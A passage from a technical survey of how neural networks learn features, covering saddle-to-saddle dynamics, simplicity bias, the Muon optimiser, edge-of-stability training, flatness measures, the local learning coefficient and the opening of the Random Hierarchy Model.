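These mechanisms lead to different predictions, and simulations confirmed them. Widening a linear network hardly changed its loss curve. The simulations also tested a linear version of self-attention, the component of language models that combines information from different words. Widening this model shortened its plateaus, because its units are quadratic and adding units shrinks the gap between the largest starting weight and the next largest. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau but the first in the linear network, while the attention model kept its plateaus.

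In the simulations, a linear network that starts with large weights of exactly the rank it needs also learns low-rank features, even though its loss falls smoothly and exponentially, as in lazy training. A loss curve of this shape is therefore not enough to establish that training is lazy.

The theory predicts that a network gains complexity each time it escapes a saddle point, where complexity means the number of units needed to represent the function it has learned. This is the rank for linear networks, the number of kinks for ReLU networks, the number of filters for convolutional networks and the number of heads for attention models. By this measure, one filter that looks like random noise is simpler than two clean edge filters. So the theory can explain why a network would use few filters before many, but not why it would learn edges before textures.

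Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, come closer to predicting which feature appears next. In their approximation of a two-layer network with very small initial weights, every neuron starts dormant. A dormant neuron i, with output f_i, has the utility

U_i = average over x of f_i(x) · r(x)

where r is the residual, the part of the target that the active neurons don't yet fit. A dormant neuron's direction changes much faster than its size, so it turns towards higher utility while contributing almost nothing to the output. The first neuron to reach size 1 becomes active, and all the active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the residual, and the remaining dormant neurons compete to fit what is left.

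In this account, each new feature depends on the errors left by the earlier ones. Kunin and colleagues used it to predict how a network trained on modular addition learns waves of different frequencies, in decreasing order of their coefficients. They proved for diagonal linear networks, which multiply two weights for each input coordinate, that the approximation becomes exact as the initial weights shrink to zero, but there is still no general proof.

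### What is proved for deep nonlinear networks

Zhang and colleagues prove that the inherited points of zero gradient and the invariant manifolds exist in deep networks, but they analyze how the weights move between them only in two-layer networks. They conjecture that the same mechanisms operate in each layer of a deeper network. Most proofs about how the weights move in deep nonlinear networks concern the first escape, when training leaves the saddle at zero.

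In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied the directions in which the weights of a fully connected ReLU network can grow away from zero in a straight line. They proved that in the fastest such direction, the deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor that grows at least as fast as ℓ^(1/4). ReLU has almost no effect in the deeper layers because nearly all of its inputs there are positive. The first few layers can have a higher rank. For one small dataset in the paper, the first layer has rank two and all later layers have rank one.

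The guarantee is weak at realistic depths. If the escape speed is half the maximum that the sizes of the inputs and the initial gradient allow, the bound does not constrain any layer before roughly the 450th. The guarantee also concerns the fastest escape direction, and gradient descent may leave along a slower one. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that training then visits further saddles with increasing "bottleneck rank", the smallest number of dimensions through which the network's function can pass between input and output.

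For smooth nonlinearities such as tanh, Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived how long the first escape takes. The answer depends on the number r of layers that start with small weights of scale ε, while the total depth affects only the constants:

| Layers with small initial weights | Escape time grows as | For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants |
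|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | a constant | 1 |
| r = 2 | ln(1/ε) | 4.6 |
| r = 3 | 1/ε | 100 |
| r = 4 | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

The escape time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between the inputs and the target. The theory doesn't cover targets for which this correlation is zero. (Leap complexity, which measures how many new inputs a network has to combine at once, deals with some of those.)

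Rawal and DeWeese also found that when a target is made of several nonlinear features, the network leaves the saddle once, with all the features mixed in fixed proportions, rather than once per feature. This makes sense because a smooth network with tiny weights is almost linear, and a linear network with a single output has only one mode to learn. The result may not carry over to image classifiers, which have many outputs, but it shows that a sudden drop in the loss doesn't have to correspond to a single feature.

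No one has yet proved that a deep convolutional network with ordinary initial weights passes from saddle to saddle. The theories also assume infinitely small steps, but in practice the steps are often large enough that the sharpness of the loss affects the path.

### Low-order statistics come first in real images

Experiments on real networks support the broader claim that training starts with simple functions of the data. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that networks begin by learning essentially a linear classifier. The paper does not settle why this happens or which measure of complexity is right.

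Networks may learn to use lower-order statistics of the data before higher-order ones. The mean of each pixel is a first-order statistic, the covariances between pixels are second-order, and the cumulants in Ingrosso and Goldt's analysis are fourth-order. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained networks on a series of artificial datasets that approximated the real data more and more precisely. Early in training, these networks did about as well on real images as networks trained on the real images.

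Belrose, Pope and colleagues reversed this design in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). They trained networks on real images and tested them throughout training on artificial ones. If a network uses only low-order statistics, giving images of class A the low-order statistics of class B should make the network classify them as B. Removing all higher-order information should not reduce its accuracy.

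In the first test, the researchers adjusted each pixel's values to match their distribution in another class, leaving the relations between pixels mostly intact. A photograph of a Pekinese dog edited to match the goldfish class still looks like a dog to us, with reddish fur and slightly darker grass. Between about 16 and 4,096 training steps, networks tended to assign CIFAR-10 images edited this way to the class whose statistics they had been given. The effect peaked at around step 512 and then faded.

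The second test used generated images that matched a class's means and covariances but were otherwise as random as possible. The artificial CIFAR-10 images look nothing like aeroplanes or cats. Networks still classified them well early in training, but lost this ability later as they came to depend on higher-order statistics.

Belrose and colleagues motivate this order with a Taylor expansion of the expected loss. Each term is a statistic of the data multiplied by a derivative of the loss and divided by a factorial, so the higher-order terms are tiny at first. This is a plausibility argument, since it assumes well-behaved derivatives, and ReLU networks don't strictly have such an expansion. The experiments are better evidence because they test how changing the statistics affects the network's answers.

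The results don't fit well with the idea that networks learn edges first. A network that mistakes a slightly recoloured aeroplane for a bird is relying on average colour and brightness, not on edges. If local filters need higher-order statistics to form, as they did on Ingrosso and Goldt's artificial images, we might expect first-layer filters to resemble waves before they resemble edges. This is still a guess, because Belrose and colleagues tested the networks' outputs, not their filters.

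Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, checked the linear theory against the weights of practical networks, including a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. The largest singular values of a weight matrix grew disproportionately, as the theory predicts. Removing the smaller half of the singular values from nearly every layer left performance close to that of the full network. Training on random labels gave the middle layers a higher effective rank, meaning their singular values were more evenly spread.

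However, the exact solution for linear networks requires the singular vectors of neighbouring layers to line up from the start, which lets each mode pass through the network without mixing with the others. In VGG-16 they didn't line up at first, and the weak alignment that developed in the strongest directions later faded. Weight decay also lowers the effective rank, so a falling rank isn't specific evidence of saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

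### Which layers settle first

The theories of plateaus predict the order in which a network learns modes or units, but not which layers learn first. In the balanced linear network, a equals b throughout training, so both layers learn each mode at the same time. Zhang and colleagues list as an open question which layers of a deep network take on new units when its complexity increases.

*SVCCA*'s finding that layers settle from the input upwards therefore needs its own explanation. Raghu and colleagues compared layers at different times in training by treating each neuron as a list of its activations on many images and comparing the spaces that these lists span. With this method, two layers can match even if their neurons have swapped roles.

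However, a layer that resembles its final form early in training may have changed quickly and then stopped, or it may never have moved far from its random start. According to work reviewed in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, shallow layers stay closer to their initial weights than deep ones. Other work reviewed there finds that the loss is smoother with respect to the shallow layers, which would let them converge quickly. To decide between the two explanations, we would also have to compare each layer's final form with its initial one.

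The same ambiguity affects *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025), which shows the first-layer filters of a ResNet-18 after 13, 42 and 1,000 passes through the data. The filters look almost the same each time, which supports the idea that they settle early. But the comparison is by eye and begins at pass 13, so the filters could have formed in the first few passes or hardly changed since initialization.

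Yunis found an order within layers instead of between them. In each weight matrix, the directions with the largest singular values reached their final orientation before the weaker ones did. A layer that looks unfinished in a comparison of whole layers may therefore already contain its most important features. That would also be consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, in which AlexNet's first layer stopped improving when trained alone but improved further once all the layers trained together.

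### When the network never reaches the second feature

In the linear example, the network eventually learns the weak mode because learning the other modes doesn't reduce that mode's error. When two features predict the same label, learning either one reduces the same error. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a dataset to test this case in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each image has a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always pairs a 0 with a car and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck, so either half of the image is enough to determine the label.

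After training networks on 50,000 such images, the researchers shuffled either the digits or the photographs across the test images, so that the shuffled half no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference. The networks had learned to ignore the cars and trucks completely. Neither ensembles nor adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading examples, fixed this.

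Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. A feature needs one piece if the two classes lie on opposite sides of a point, and four if they alternate across five bands. On artificial data with both kinds of feature, networks relied only on the one-piece feature, even when noise limited its accuracy to 95% and the banded features allowed 100%. The researchers proved that networks with one hidden layer have this bias on a stylised version of such data.

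The shared error may explain this, because once the network can predict the label from the digit, the coefficients δ_p in the filter gradient become small for every patch in the image, including the patches that show a truck. Frequencies compete in the same way in Pinson and colleagues' linear convolutional network. The experiment shows that the bias can be strong, but it may usually be weaker, since photographs rarely contain a cue as simple and reliable as the digit.

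### Changing the bias through the optimiser

If the order of learning comes from the path that gradient descent takes, a different update rule should change that order. This can be tested with Muon, an optimiser that some developers now use for large language models. Muon applies momentum to the gradient of a weight matrix, then sets all nonzero singular values of the result to approximately 1, so the weights move at about the same speed in every direction the update contains.

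Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version of Muon without momentum. In the two-weight example, a and b now grow at constant speed, so s = t². Both modes grow together without plateaus, and the weaker mode (σ = 1) reaches its target at time 1, before the stronger mode (σ = 4) does at time 2.

They also trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position indicated the correct digit. The network relied on the digit's shape for much longer when trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) than with Muon. On test images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit, the SGD network more often predicted the digit shown, while the Muon network more often predicted the digit indicated by the pixel. The images and labels were the same, so the optimiser had changed which feature dominated.

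Neither optimiser was better in general. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel bright enough to be the stronger feature, the network trained with SGD relied mainly on the pixel, and the one trained with Muon did better on images that contained only a digit. A bias towards the strongest feature helps when we want the network to use that feature.

The bias can also encourage a network to reuse features. In another experiment, a linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected through one shared layer, and the underlying task was the same for every pair. The researchers trained it on 14 of the 49 possible pairs. With SGD, the network also gave correct outputs for the other 35 pairs, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4, which matches the dimension of the task. With the simplified Muon, the network memorised the 14 pairs and failed on the rest.

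Yunis used Muon, which learns all directions equally fast, to train a small fully connected network on the dataset of digits and photographs, but the network still didn't use the photographs. This may be because Muon equalises directions already present in the gradient, while telling cars from trucks requires a nonlinear combination of many pixels that no single direction provides.

A more forceful method did work. Yunis trained the network to convergence, recorded the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix, and prevented a new network from using them. Repeating this many times produced networks that relied on the photographs. Swapping the cars and trucks made no difference in the first rounds but raised the error above 70% in later ones. The first network's strongest directions were digit detectors. Later networks used finer and finer curves in the digits, and used the photographs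 only when little usable signal remained in the digits. Error on ordinary test images also rose over the rounds, so the method seems closer to removing the easy feature than to teaching the network both.

The method brought little benefit on a larger task. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images and measured how well a linear classifier could use their combined features to sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes.

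| Source of the features | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Networks from different random starts | 29.8% |
| Networks barred from earlier directions | 30.4% |
| Networks with a penalty for similar representations | 35.7% |

Barring directions added almost nothing to what different random starts already gave. Yunis suspects that the networks rebuilt the same features in rearranged channels, which satisfies the restriction without adding information. The penalty in the last row avoids this because it compares which images a network represents as similar, and rearranging the channels doesn't change that. The penalty improved image features considerably, but in language models it did no better than different random starts.

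## Curvature of the loss and what the learning rate selects

The theories of plateaus assume infinitely small steps. Real steps are finite, which limits how sharply the loss can curve where training settles. The learning rate can therefore affect which solution a network reaches, as well as how quickly it gets there.

### The stability limit

Close to a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature, or second derivative. The gradient is λx, so a step of gradient descent changes x to

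x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.01. If the curvature λ is 150, each step multiplies x, the displacement from the minimum, by −0.5, so it overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. If λ is 200, the multiplier is −1 and x jumps back and forth forever. If λ is 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is about 117 times as large. Gradient descent is therefore stable only if λ is below 2/η, which is 200 here.

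In a network, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights form a matrix called the Hessian. On a quadratic loss, the error along each eigenvector of this matrix evolves separately, with that eigenvector's eigenvalue as λ. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and it is the first to exceed the limit.

In the two-weight network from the linear theory, with loss ½(σ − ab)², this limit can determine which weights gradient descent settles on, even among weights that compute the same function. The sharpness at any minimum is a² + b². With σ = 1, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give ab = 1, but the first pair has a sharpness of 2 and the second has a sharpness of about 100. A learning rate of 0.1 puts the limit at 20, so gradient descent can settle at the first minimum but not at the second.

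### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness during full-batch training, which uses every example at each step. Sharpness tended to keep rising while it was below 2/η, a pattern they call progressive sharpening. In a VGG trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping it below 2/η throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009, which would make training impractically slow.

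At ordinary learning rates, the sharpness reaches the limit. In a small fully connected network with η = 0.01, the weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The loss still fell overall, with short-term ups and downs, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the limit of 200. This regime is called the edge of stability. On a quadratic loss, training would have diverged. When Cohen and colleagues cut a learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300, so the higher learning rate had been keeping it from rising.

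Sharpening was weaker in wider networks, and in the infinitely wide lazy limit the Hessian barely changes. Progressive sharpening is therefore a sign that training has left the lazy regime, but it doesn't show which features the network is learning.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, set out the explanation that Alex Damian and colleagues gave in 2023 for why training doesn't diverge. Let S be the sharpness and x the displacement along the sharpest direction. The displacement adds about ½Sx² to the loss. Gradient descent can reduce this extra loss by reducing S, so large oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. If y is the amount by which S exceeds 2/η, then approximately

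x(t+1) = −(1 + ηy(t)) x(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + η(α − ½βx(t)²)

α is the rate of progressive sharpening and β is the strength of the push towards flatness. While x is small, y rises. Once y is positive, the oscillation grows. When x² exceeds 2α/β, y starts to fall. Once y is negative, the oscillation shrinks, and the cycle begins again. This mechanism is called self-stabilisation.

Something similar happens in the two-weight network. With σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the limit is 20. Suppose training starts at a = 5 and b = 0.22, where a² + b² is about 25. The error ab − 1 changes sign at every step and grows in size from 0.1 to about 4. It then shrinks toward zero, and the weights settle at a minimum with a sharpness of about 13. Infinitely small steps would leave a² − b² unchanged, but each finite step multiplies it by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so the large errors bring the two weights closer in size and make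 the minimum flatter.

At some learning rates, self-stabilisation can't prevent divergence. *Edge Flow* (2026), which models these oscillations in continuous time, reports one small network where gradient descent with η = 0.4 diverged within a few steps.

With small random batches, the sharpness settles below 2/η. Liao and colleagues attribute this to gradient noise, which enlarges the oscillation and so strengthens the push towards flatness. They predict that the sharpness settles ηβν/(4α) below 2/η, where ν is the variance of the noise along the sharpest direction. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so training with them should reach flatter solutions. Measurements in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 agreed with the prediction.

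It is less clear why the sharpness rises in the first place. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, starts from an exact identity. If step k has length d_k and average curvature r_k along its path (with more weight on the beginning), then

Σ_k d_k² (2/η − r_k) = 2 × (total fall in the loss)

The total fall in the loss is finite, so if the sum of squared step lengths grows without bound, the weighted average of r_k must approach 2/η. Litman presents this as the reason training is forced to the edge from any starting point, but gradient descent on a quadratic with λ below 2/η satisfies the same identity without ever getting near the edge, because its steps shrink and their squares add up to a finite number. The identity therefore explains what value the curvature must approach on average if the steps don't die out, but not why a network's sharpness rises. According to *A Journey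 to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only if the model's stabilised sharpness is above its initial sharpness and the learning rate is small enough to allow the increase.

### Which training examples gain at the edge

In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether staying at the edge changes what a network learns. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared error. When the sharpness first reached 200, they split the run into two branches. One kept the learning rate of 0.01 and stayed at the edge. The other halved the learning rate, which raised the limit to 400, so it left the edge until its sharpness reached the new limit. Because the second branch took smaller steps, they compared the branches at equal values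 of learning rate times number of steps.

They tracked four groups of 50 images each:

| Group | Images in the group | Branch with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers | Close to the average image of their class | Left the edge |
| Boundary points | Similar to a mixture of cars and trucks | Left the edge |
| Input-outliers | Typical images pushed far away from the other class, with correct labels | Stayed at the edge |
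| Output-outliers | Typical images with the wrong label | Stayed at the edge |

A smaller learning rate that simply slowed everything down would not help two groups and hurt the other two. Kwag and colleagues explain the pattern through self-stabilisation. The push towards flatness moves all the weights, and a group gains if that movement also happens to lower its own loss. As a practical measure of this, they used

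‖g‖² cos²θ

where g is the gradient of the group's average loss and θ is the angle between g and the sharpest direction. A group needs both factors to be large, and the researchers removed them one at a time.

The second factor is alignment. For the input-outliers, cos²θ came close to 1 as training reached the edge, while for boundary points it stayed below 0.2. The researchers had pushed all the input-outliers in each class in the same direction. When they pushed them equally far in random directions, the alignment collapsed and the advantage mostly disappeared. So the examples have to be unusual in the same way for their gradients to add up.

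The first factor is persistence, meaning that the gradient must not fade. The researchers repeated the experiment with the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes once the network classifies an example correctly and confidently. The input-outliers' gradients still pointed along the sharpest direction but had become tiny. Only the mislabelled images reached a lower training loss from training at the edge of stability, which means the network learned their wrong labels.

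Because the input-outliers were artificial, Kwag and colleagues also checked the natural training images. The rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its alignment with the sharpest direction was −0.11 while the sharpness was still rising, and 0.39 at the edge of stability. This modest correlation turned negative later in training, so unusual images tend to align more with the sharpest direction only temporarily.

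The trade-off also appeared in a small convolutional network and a 14-layer ResNet, but different groups gained: both kinds of outlier in the convolutional network, and mainly the mislabelled images in the ResNet. The measure above still predicted which groups gained, but distance in pixels no longer did, because convolutional layers change which images are unusual in the features passed to the rest of the network. The learned features therefore helped to determine the sharpest direction.

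The effect faded with more classes. On small ImageNet images, the input-outliers gained from staying at the edge of stability with two or three classes, but with five or ten, every group did better after leaving it. With more classes, several sharp directions compete, and the network has already fitted the input-outliers by the time training reaches the edge. It is therefore doubtful that the same trade-off matters much in a network with 1,000 classes. There were also signs that training at the edge improves robustness when boundary points dominate the sharpest direction, but those results come from a single random seed.

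### How oscillation can teach weak features

In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, networks that could read a digit never learned to use the photograph below it, perhaps because the error had already vanished once they could read the digit. A large learning rate could change this by keeping the error from vanishing. *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this idea for a two-layer convolutional network.

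In one study, each artificial image has three patches. One always contains a weak feature, a small-magnitude pattern that indicates the class. In most images, another contains a strong feature that also indicates the class. The rest is noise. With a small learning rate, the network fits the labels using the strong feature, and its response to the weak one stays about as small as at the start, so it fails on images that lack the strong feature. With a large learning rate, it can learn both features.

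The reason is that the overshoots and undershoots don't cancel. Take a single filter whose response to the strong feature is z, and let the output be z², with a target of 1. The gradient step changes z in proportion to the error times z. Suppose that z alternates between two values:

| | Response z | Output z² | Error 1 − z² | Error × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undershoot | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.360 | 0.288 |
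| Overshoot | 1.121 | 1.257 | −0.257 | −0.288 |

The last column adds up to zero, so the strong feature makes no net progress, but the errors add up to about 0.1. A filter's response to the weak feature hardly changes over the cycle, so its updates are nearly proportional to the errors, and that response grows a little with each cycle.

The theorem assumes that the oscillation stays above a certain size and that the weak feature is a fixed pattern that a single filter can match. The photographs of cars and trucks were much harder to learn from than such a pattern. Lu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with learning rates of 0.75 and 0.01. The larger rate gave a much noisier loss curve and clearly higher test accuracy, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that weak features caused the improvement.

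*Catapults in SGD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) connects large steps to features more directly. It gives evidence that spikes in the training loss are "catapults", brief instabilities in a few leading directions of the tangent kernel. The spikes brought the network's average gradient outer product closer to that of the true predictor. Smaller batches caused more spikes, a closer match and better test performance. This is evidence that instability can change which input directions a network responds to, but the overall match doesn't show which particular filters the network learned.

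### Entropic forces and similar representations

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, use the finite size of steps to explain why separately trained networks often learn similar representations. To a first approximation, a finite step of gradient descent follows the same path as infinitely small steps on a modified loss:

L(θ) + (η/4) · average over batches of ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient for one batch. The second term favours weights whose gradients are small, and Ziyin and colleagues call its effect an entropic force, by analogy with physics.

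In the two-weight network, the squared gradient is (ab − σ)²(a² + b²). If the labels are noisy, the error is never zero on all examples at once, so the penalty favours a small a² + b². Weights with the same product ab have the same loss, and among them the penalty selects a = b.

In deep linear networks, most solutions that fit the data have unrelated hidden layers, because one layer can apply any invertible transformation that the next layer undoes. The entropic force favours balanced gradients, which removes most of this freedom. Ziyin and colleagues prove that at the global minimum of the modified loss, in the limit of a small learning rate and without weight decay, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of another up to rotation and scaling. This holds even if the two networks receive differently transformed versions of the same data. Weight decay favours balanced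 weights instead, so the match is no longer guaranteed.

Two six-layer networks trained on differently transformed MNIST digits became aligned in every pair of layers, including with the tanh nonlinearity. Two vision transformers of different sizes, both pretrained on ImageNet, were also partly aligned. The transformers are weaker evidence, since networks trained on the same images could become similar for many reasons.

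The theorem explains hierarchical features poorly. If every layer matches every other, the first layer represents the same information in the same way as the last hidden layer, which isn't what we find in trained convolutional networks. The theorem also doesn't determine the filters. Rotating a layer's responses preserves all the similarities between images, so a layer of edge filters and a layer of mixtures of those filters count as the same representation, and the energy profile doesn't distinguish them either.

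### Flatness and the rescaling objection

Researchers have long suspected that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) gives an intuitive reason. A small change to the weights moves the boundaries between classes. At a flat minimum, the boundaries can move without crossing training examples, so they probably leave a wide margin around the examples.

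Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that sharpness by itself can't determine how well a network generalises. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, for example moving from a minimum at (1, 1) to one at (10, 0.1), without changing the function or its accuracy on new data. This changes the sharpness, and using larger factors can make it as large as we like.

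One reply is to adjust measures of flatness for the scale of the weights. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* notes that rescaling makes the simplest definitions unreliable, but reports that adjusted measures correlate well with generalisation. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on how the network is parameterised.

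Another reply is that training doesn't reach all the rescaled minima. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can't settle at (10, 0.1), so that minimum doesn't rule out a correlation between sharpness and generalisation among the networks that training produces. This defends the correlation without showing that flatness causes good generalisation.

Training does not always select flat solutions either. Ziyin and colleagues derive a formula for the total curvature (the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues) of the solution that the entropic force selects in a two-layer linear network. Suppose the network has two inputs and two outputs and has to copy the inputs, and the noise in one label has 100 times the variance of the noise in the other. By their formula, the selected solution has about 2.3 times the smallest possible total curvature. With equal noise, the network reaches the flattest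 solution.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks in which sharp and flat models both generalised perfectly, and the shape of the decision boundary accounted for the difference in sharpness. A task that needs an intricate boundary may need a sharp solution. Kwag and colleagues suggest that results also conflict because limiting sharpness helps different examples in different datasets.

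### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory approaches flatness by asking how much room there is around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ∝ ε^c

The exponent c is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced as a measure of a trained network's complexity. For the loss w₁² + w₂², c is 1, so making ε 10,000 times smaller makes the volume 10,000 times smaller. For w₁²w₂⁴, c is ¼, so the volume becomes only 10 times smaller. A lower coefficient means that the weights can vary more freely without affecting the loss, so the solution takes less information to specify.

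Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of variables leave the coefficient unchanged, which answers the rescaling objection. In the two-weight network, from every minimum with ab = 1, the loss stays at zero in one direction and rises quadratically in another. The coefficient is therefore ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), even though the second is 50 times as sharp.

In the Bayesian version of the theory, the favoured solution is the one with the lowest free energy, approximately nL + c·ln n, where n is the number of examples, L is the loss and c is the solution's coefficient. A simpler solution with a loss 0.001 higher and a coefficient 2 lower is favoured until n reaches about 20,000, after which the more accurate solution is. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian, however. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) describes the Bayesian process as an idealisation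 whose predictions researchers have to test on real networks.

Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by randomly perturbing the trained weights, keeping them near their original values, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The estimates were accurate in linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true values are known. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The true values for ResNets are unknown, so the estimates are mainly useful for comparing similar networks. The coefficient also describes the whole network, so a drop could come from simpler filters, unused channels or redundant deeper layers.

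Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, use the same kind of perturbation but record the loss on each image separately and measure which images' losses rise and fall together. In Inception-v1, an ImageNet classifier, the resulting groups resembled the hierarchy of word meanings in WordNet, from which ImageNet takes its labels. Animals separated from objects, and within the animals there were groups of dogs, primates and birds. An untrained network had no such structure. During training, the broad division appeared first and the finer ones later.

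This is a hierarchy of images, though, not of features. The losses on two dog images could rise together because a perturbation damaged a fur detector, or because it damaged the final layer's weights for dog breeds. Finding out which would require perturbing one layer at a time.

### Can curvature predict an edge filter?

The sharpest direction usually involves weights throughout the network, so it doesn't correspond to any one filter. In simple models, we can work out which pattern has the highest curvature. In Chowers and Weiss's linear model, the curvature along each principal component is the variance of the patches along it. For two neighbouring pixels, brightness varies most, so it limits the learning rate, while the edge filter lies in the flattest direction. Litman shows that a two-layer linear network starts to oscillate when the learning rate η exceeds 1/σ, where σ is the strength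 of the strongest mode. There, too, curvature is highest for the pattern that dominates the data, whether or not that pattern is an edge.

Kwag and colleagues examined individual units in a toy problem with two inputs, 50 ReLU units and a cluster of eight outliers. Two units learned to respond to most of the outliers and to at most 1.5% of the other examples. One was selective from the start, and the other became selective shortly before training reached the edge of stability. So reaching the edge didn't create these features, although the loss on the outliers oscillated strongly afterwards.

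Repeating the branching experiment in a convolutional network and comparing the two branches' first-layer filters would directly test whether the edge of stability affects edge filters. For small learning rates, Chowers and Weiss's formula depends only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so it predicts the same energy profile in both branches when that product is equal. Different profiles would be evidence that the edge of stability itself shapes the filters. Kwag and colleagues compared the branches' losses and gradients, but not their filters.

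## When deep networks can learn hierarchical data: the Random Hierarchy Model

Patch statistics, saddle points and curvature help explain individual filters and the course of training, but not why later layers should build on earlier ones. This is hard to study with photographs, because nobody has a list of the parts and sub-parts in each image. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore built the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial data source whose parts are all known, and used it to measure how many examples a network needs to exploit a hierarchy.

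### Generating an input from its label

The Random Hierarchy Model generates each input by expanding a class label. A rule replaces the label with s symbols, further rules replace each of those with s symbols, and so on for L levels, producing an input of d = s^L symbols. Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. Every label and symbol has m expansions, one of which is chosen at random each time. The expansions of the same symbol are synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the label. No two symbols share an expansion, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the input to the label. The rules are drawn at random once and stay fixed for the whole dataset.

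Here is a small set of rules with s = 2, L = 3, m = 2, v = 3 and two classes:

```
cat → PQ or RP      truck → QQ or PR
P → DE or FD        Q → EE or DF        R → FF or ED
D → ab or ca        E → bb or ac        F → cc or ba
```

One cat might develop like this:

```
cat
P           Q
D     E     D     F
ab    ac    ca    cc
```

The network receives only the string "abaccacc" and the label "cat". If the first D had become "ca", the string would be "caaccacc", which also has the label "cat". Generating a string takes seven choices between two expansions (one for the label, two at the next level and four at the last), so each class has 2⁷ = 128 strings. In general, a class has m^((d−1)/(s−1)) inputs. In the analogy with images, the high-level symbols are parts such as a head, and the lowest ones are edges.

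### Grouping synonyms by counting

Someone who didn't know these rules could still find out that "ab" and "ca" are synonyms, by counting how many strings of each class begin with them:

| First pair | Cats | Trucks | Hidden symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 16 | 32 | D |
| ca | 16 | 32 | D |
| bb | 16 | 16 | E |
| ac | 16 | 16 | E |
| cc | 32 | 16 | F |
| ba | 32 | 16 | F |

Synonyms must have equal counts, because the label affects the first pair only through the hidden symbol, and D turns into "ab" or "ca" equally often in both classes. Sorting the pairs by their counts recovers the three groups. Replacing each pair with the name of its group shortens the string from eight symbols to four, and repeating this shortens it to two and then to the label. Counting single letters wouldn't work as well, since "ab" and "ac" begin with the same letter but aren't synonyms.

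Cagnetta and colleagues show that gradient descent can do this counting in one step. Their simplified network sees only the first pair, and each hidden unit has a separate incoming weight for every possible pair. These weights all start equal. The unit's outgoing weights, one per class, are random and stay fixed. If a_α is the outgoing weight to class α, the first step changes the unit's response to the pair μ in proportion to

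Σ_α a_α · [N(μ, α) − N(μ)/n_c] / P

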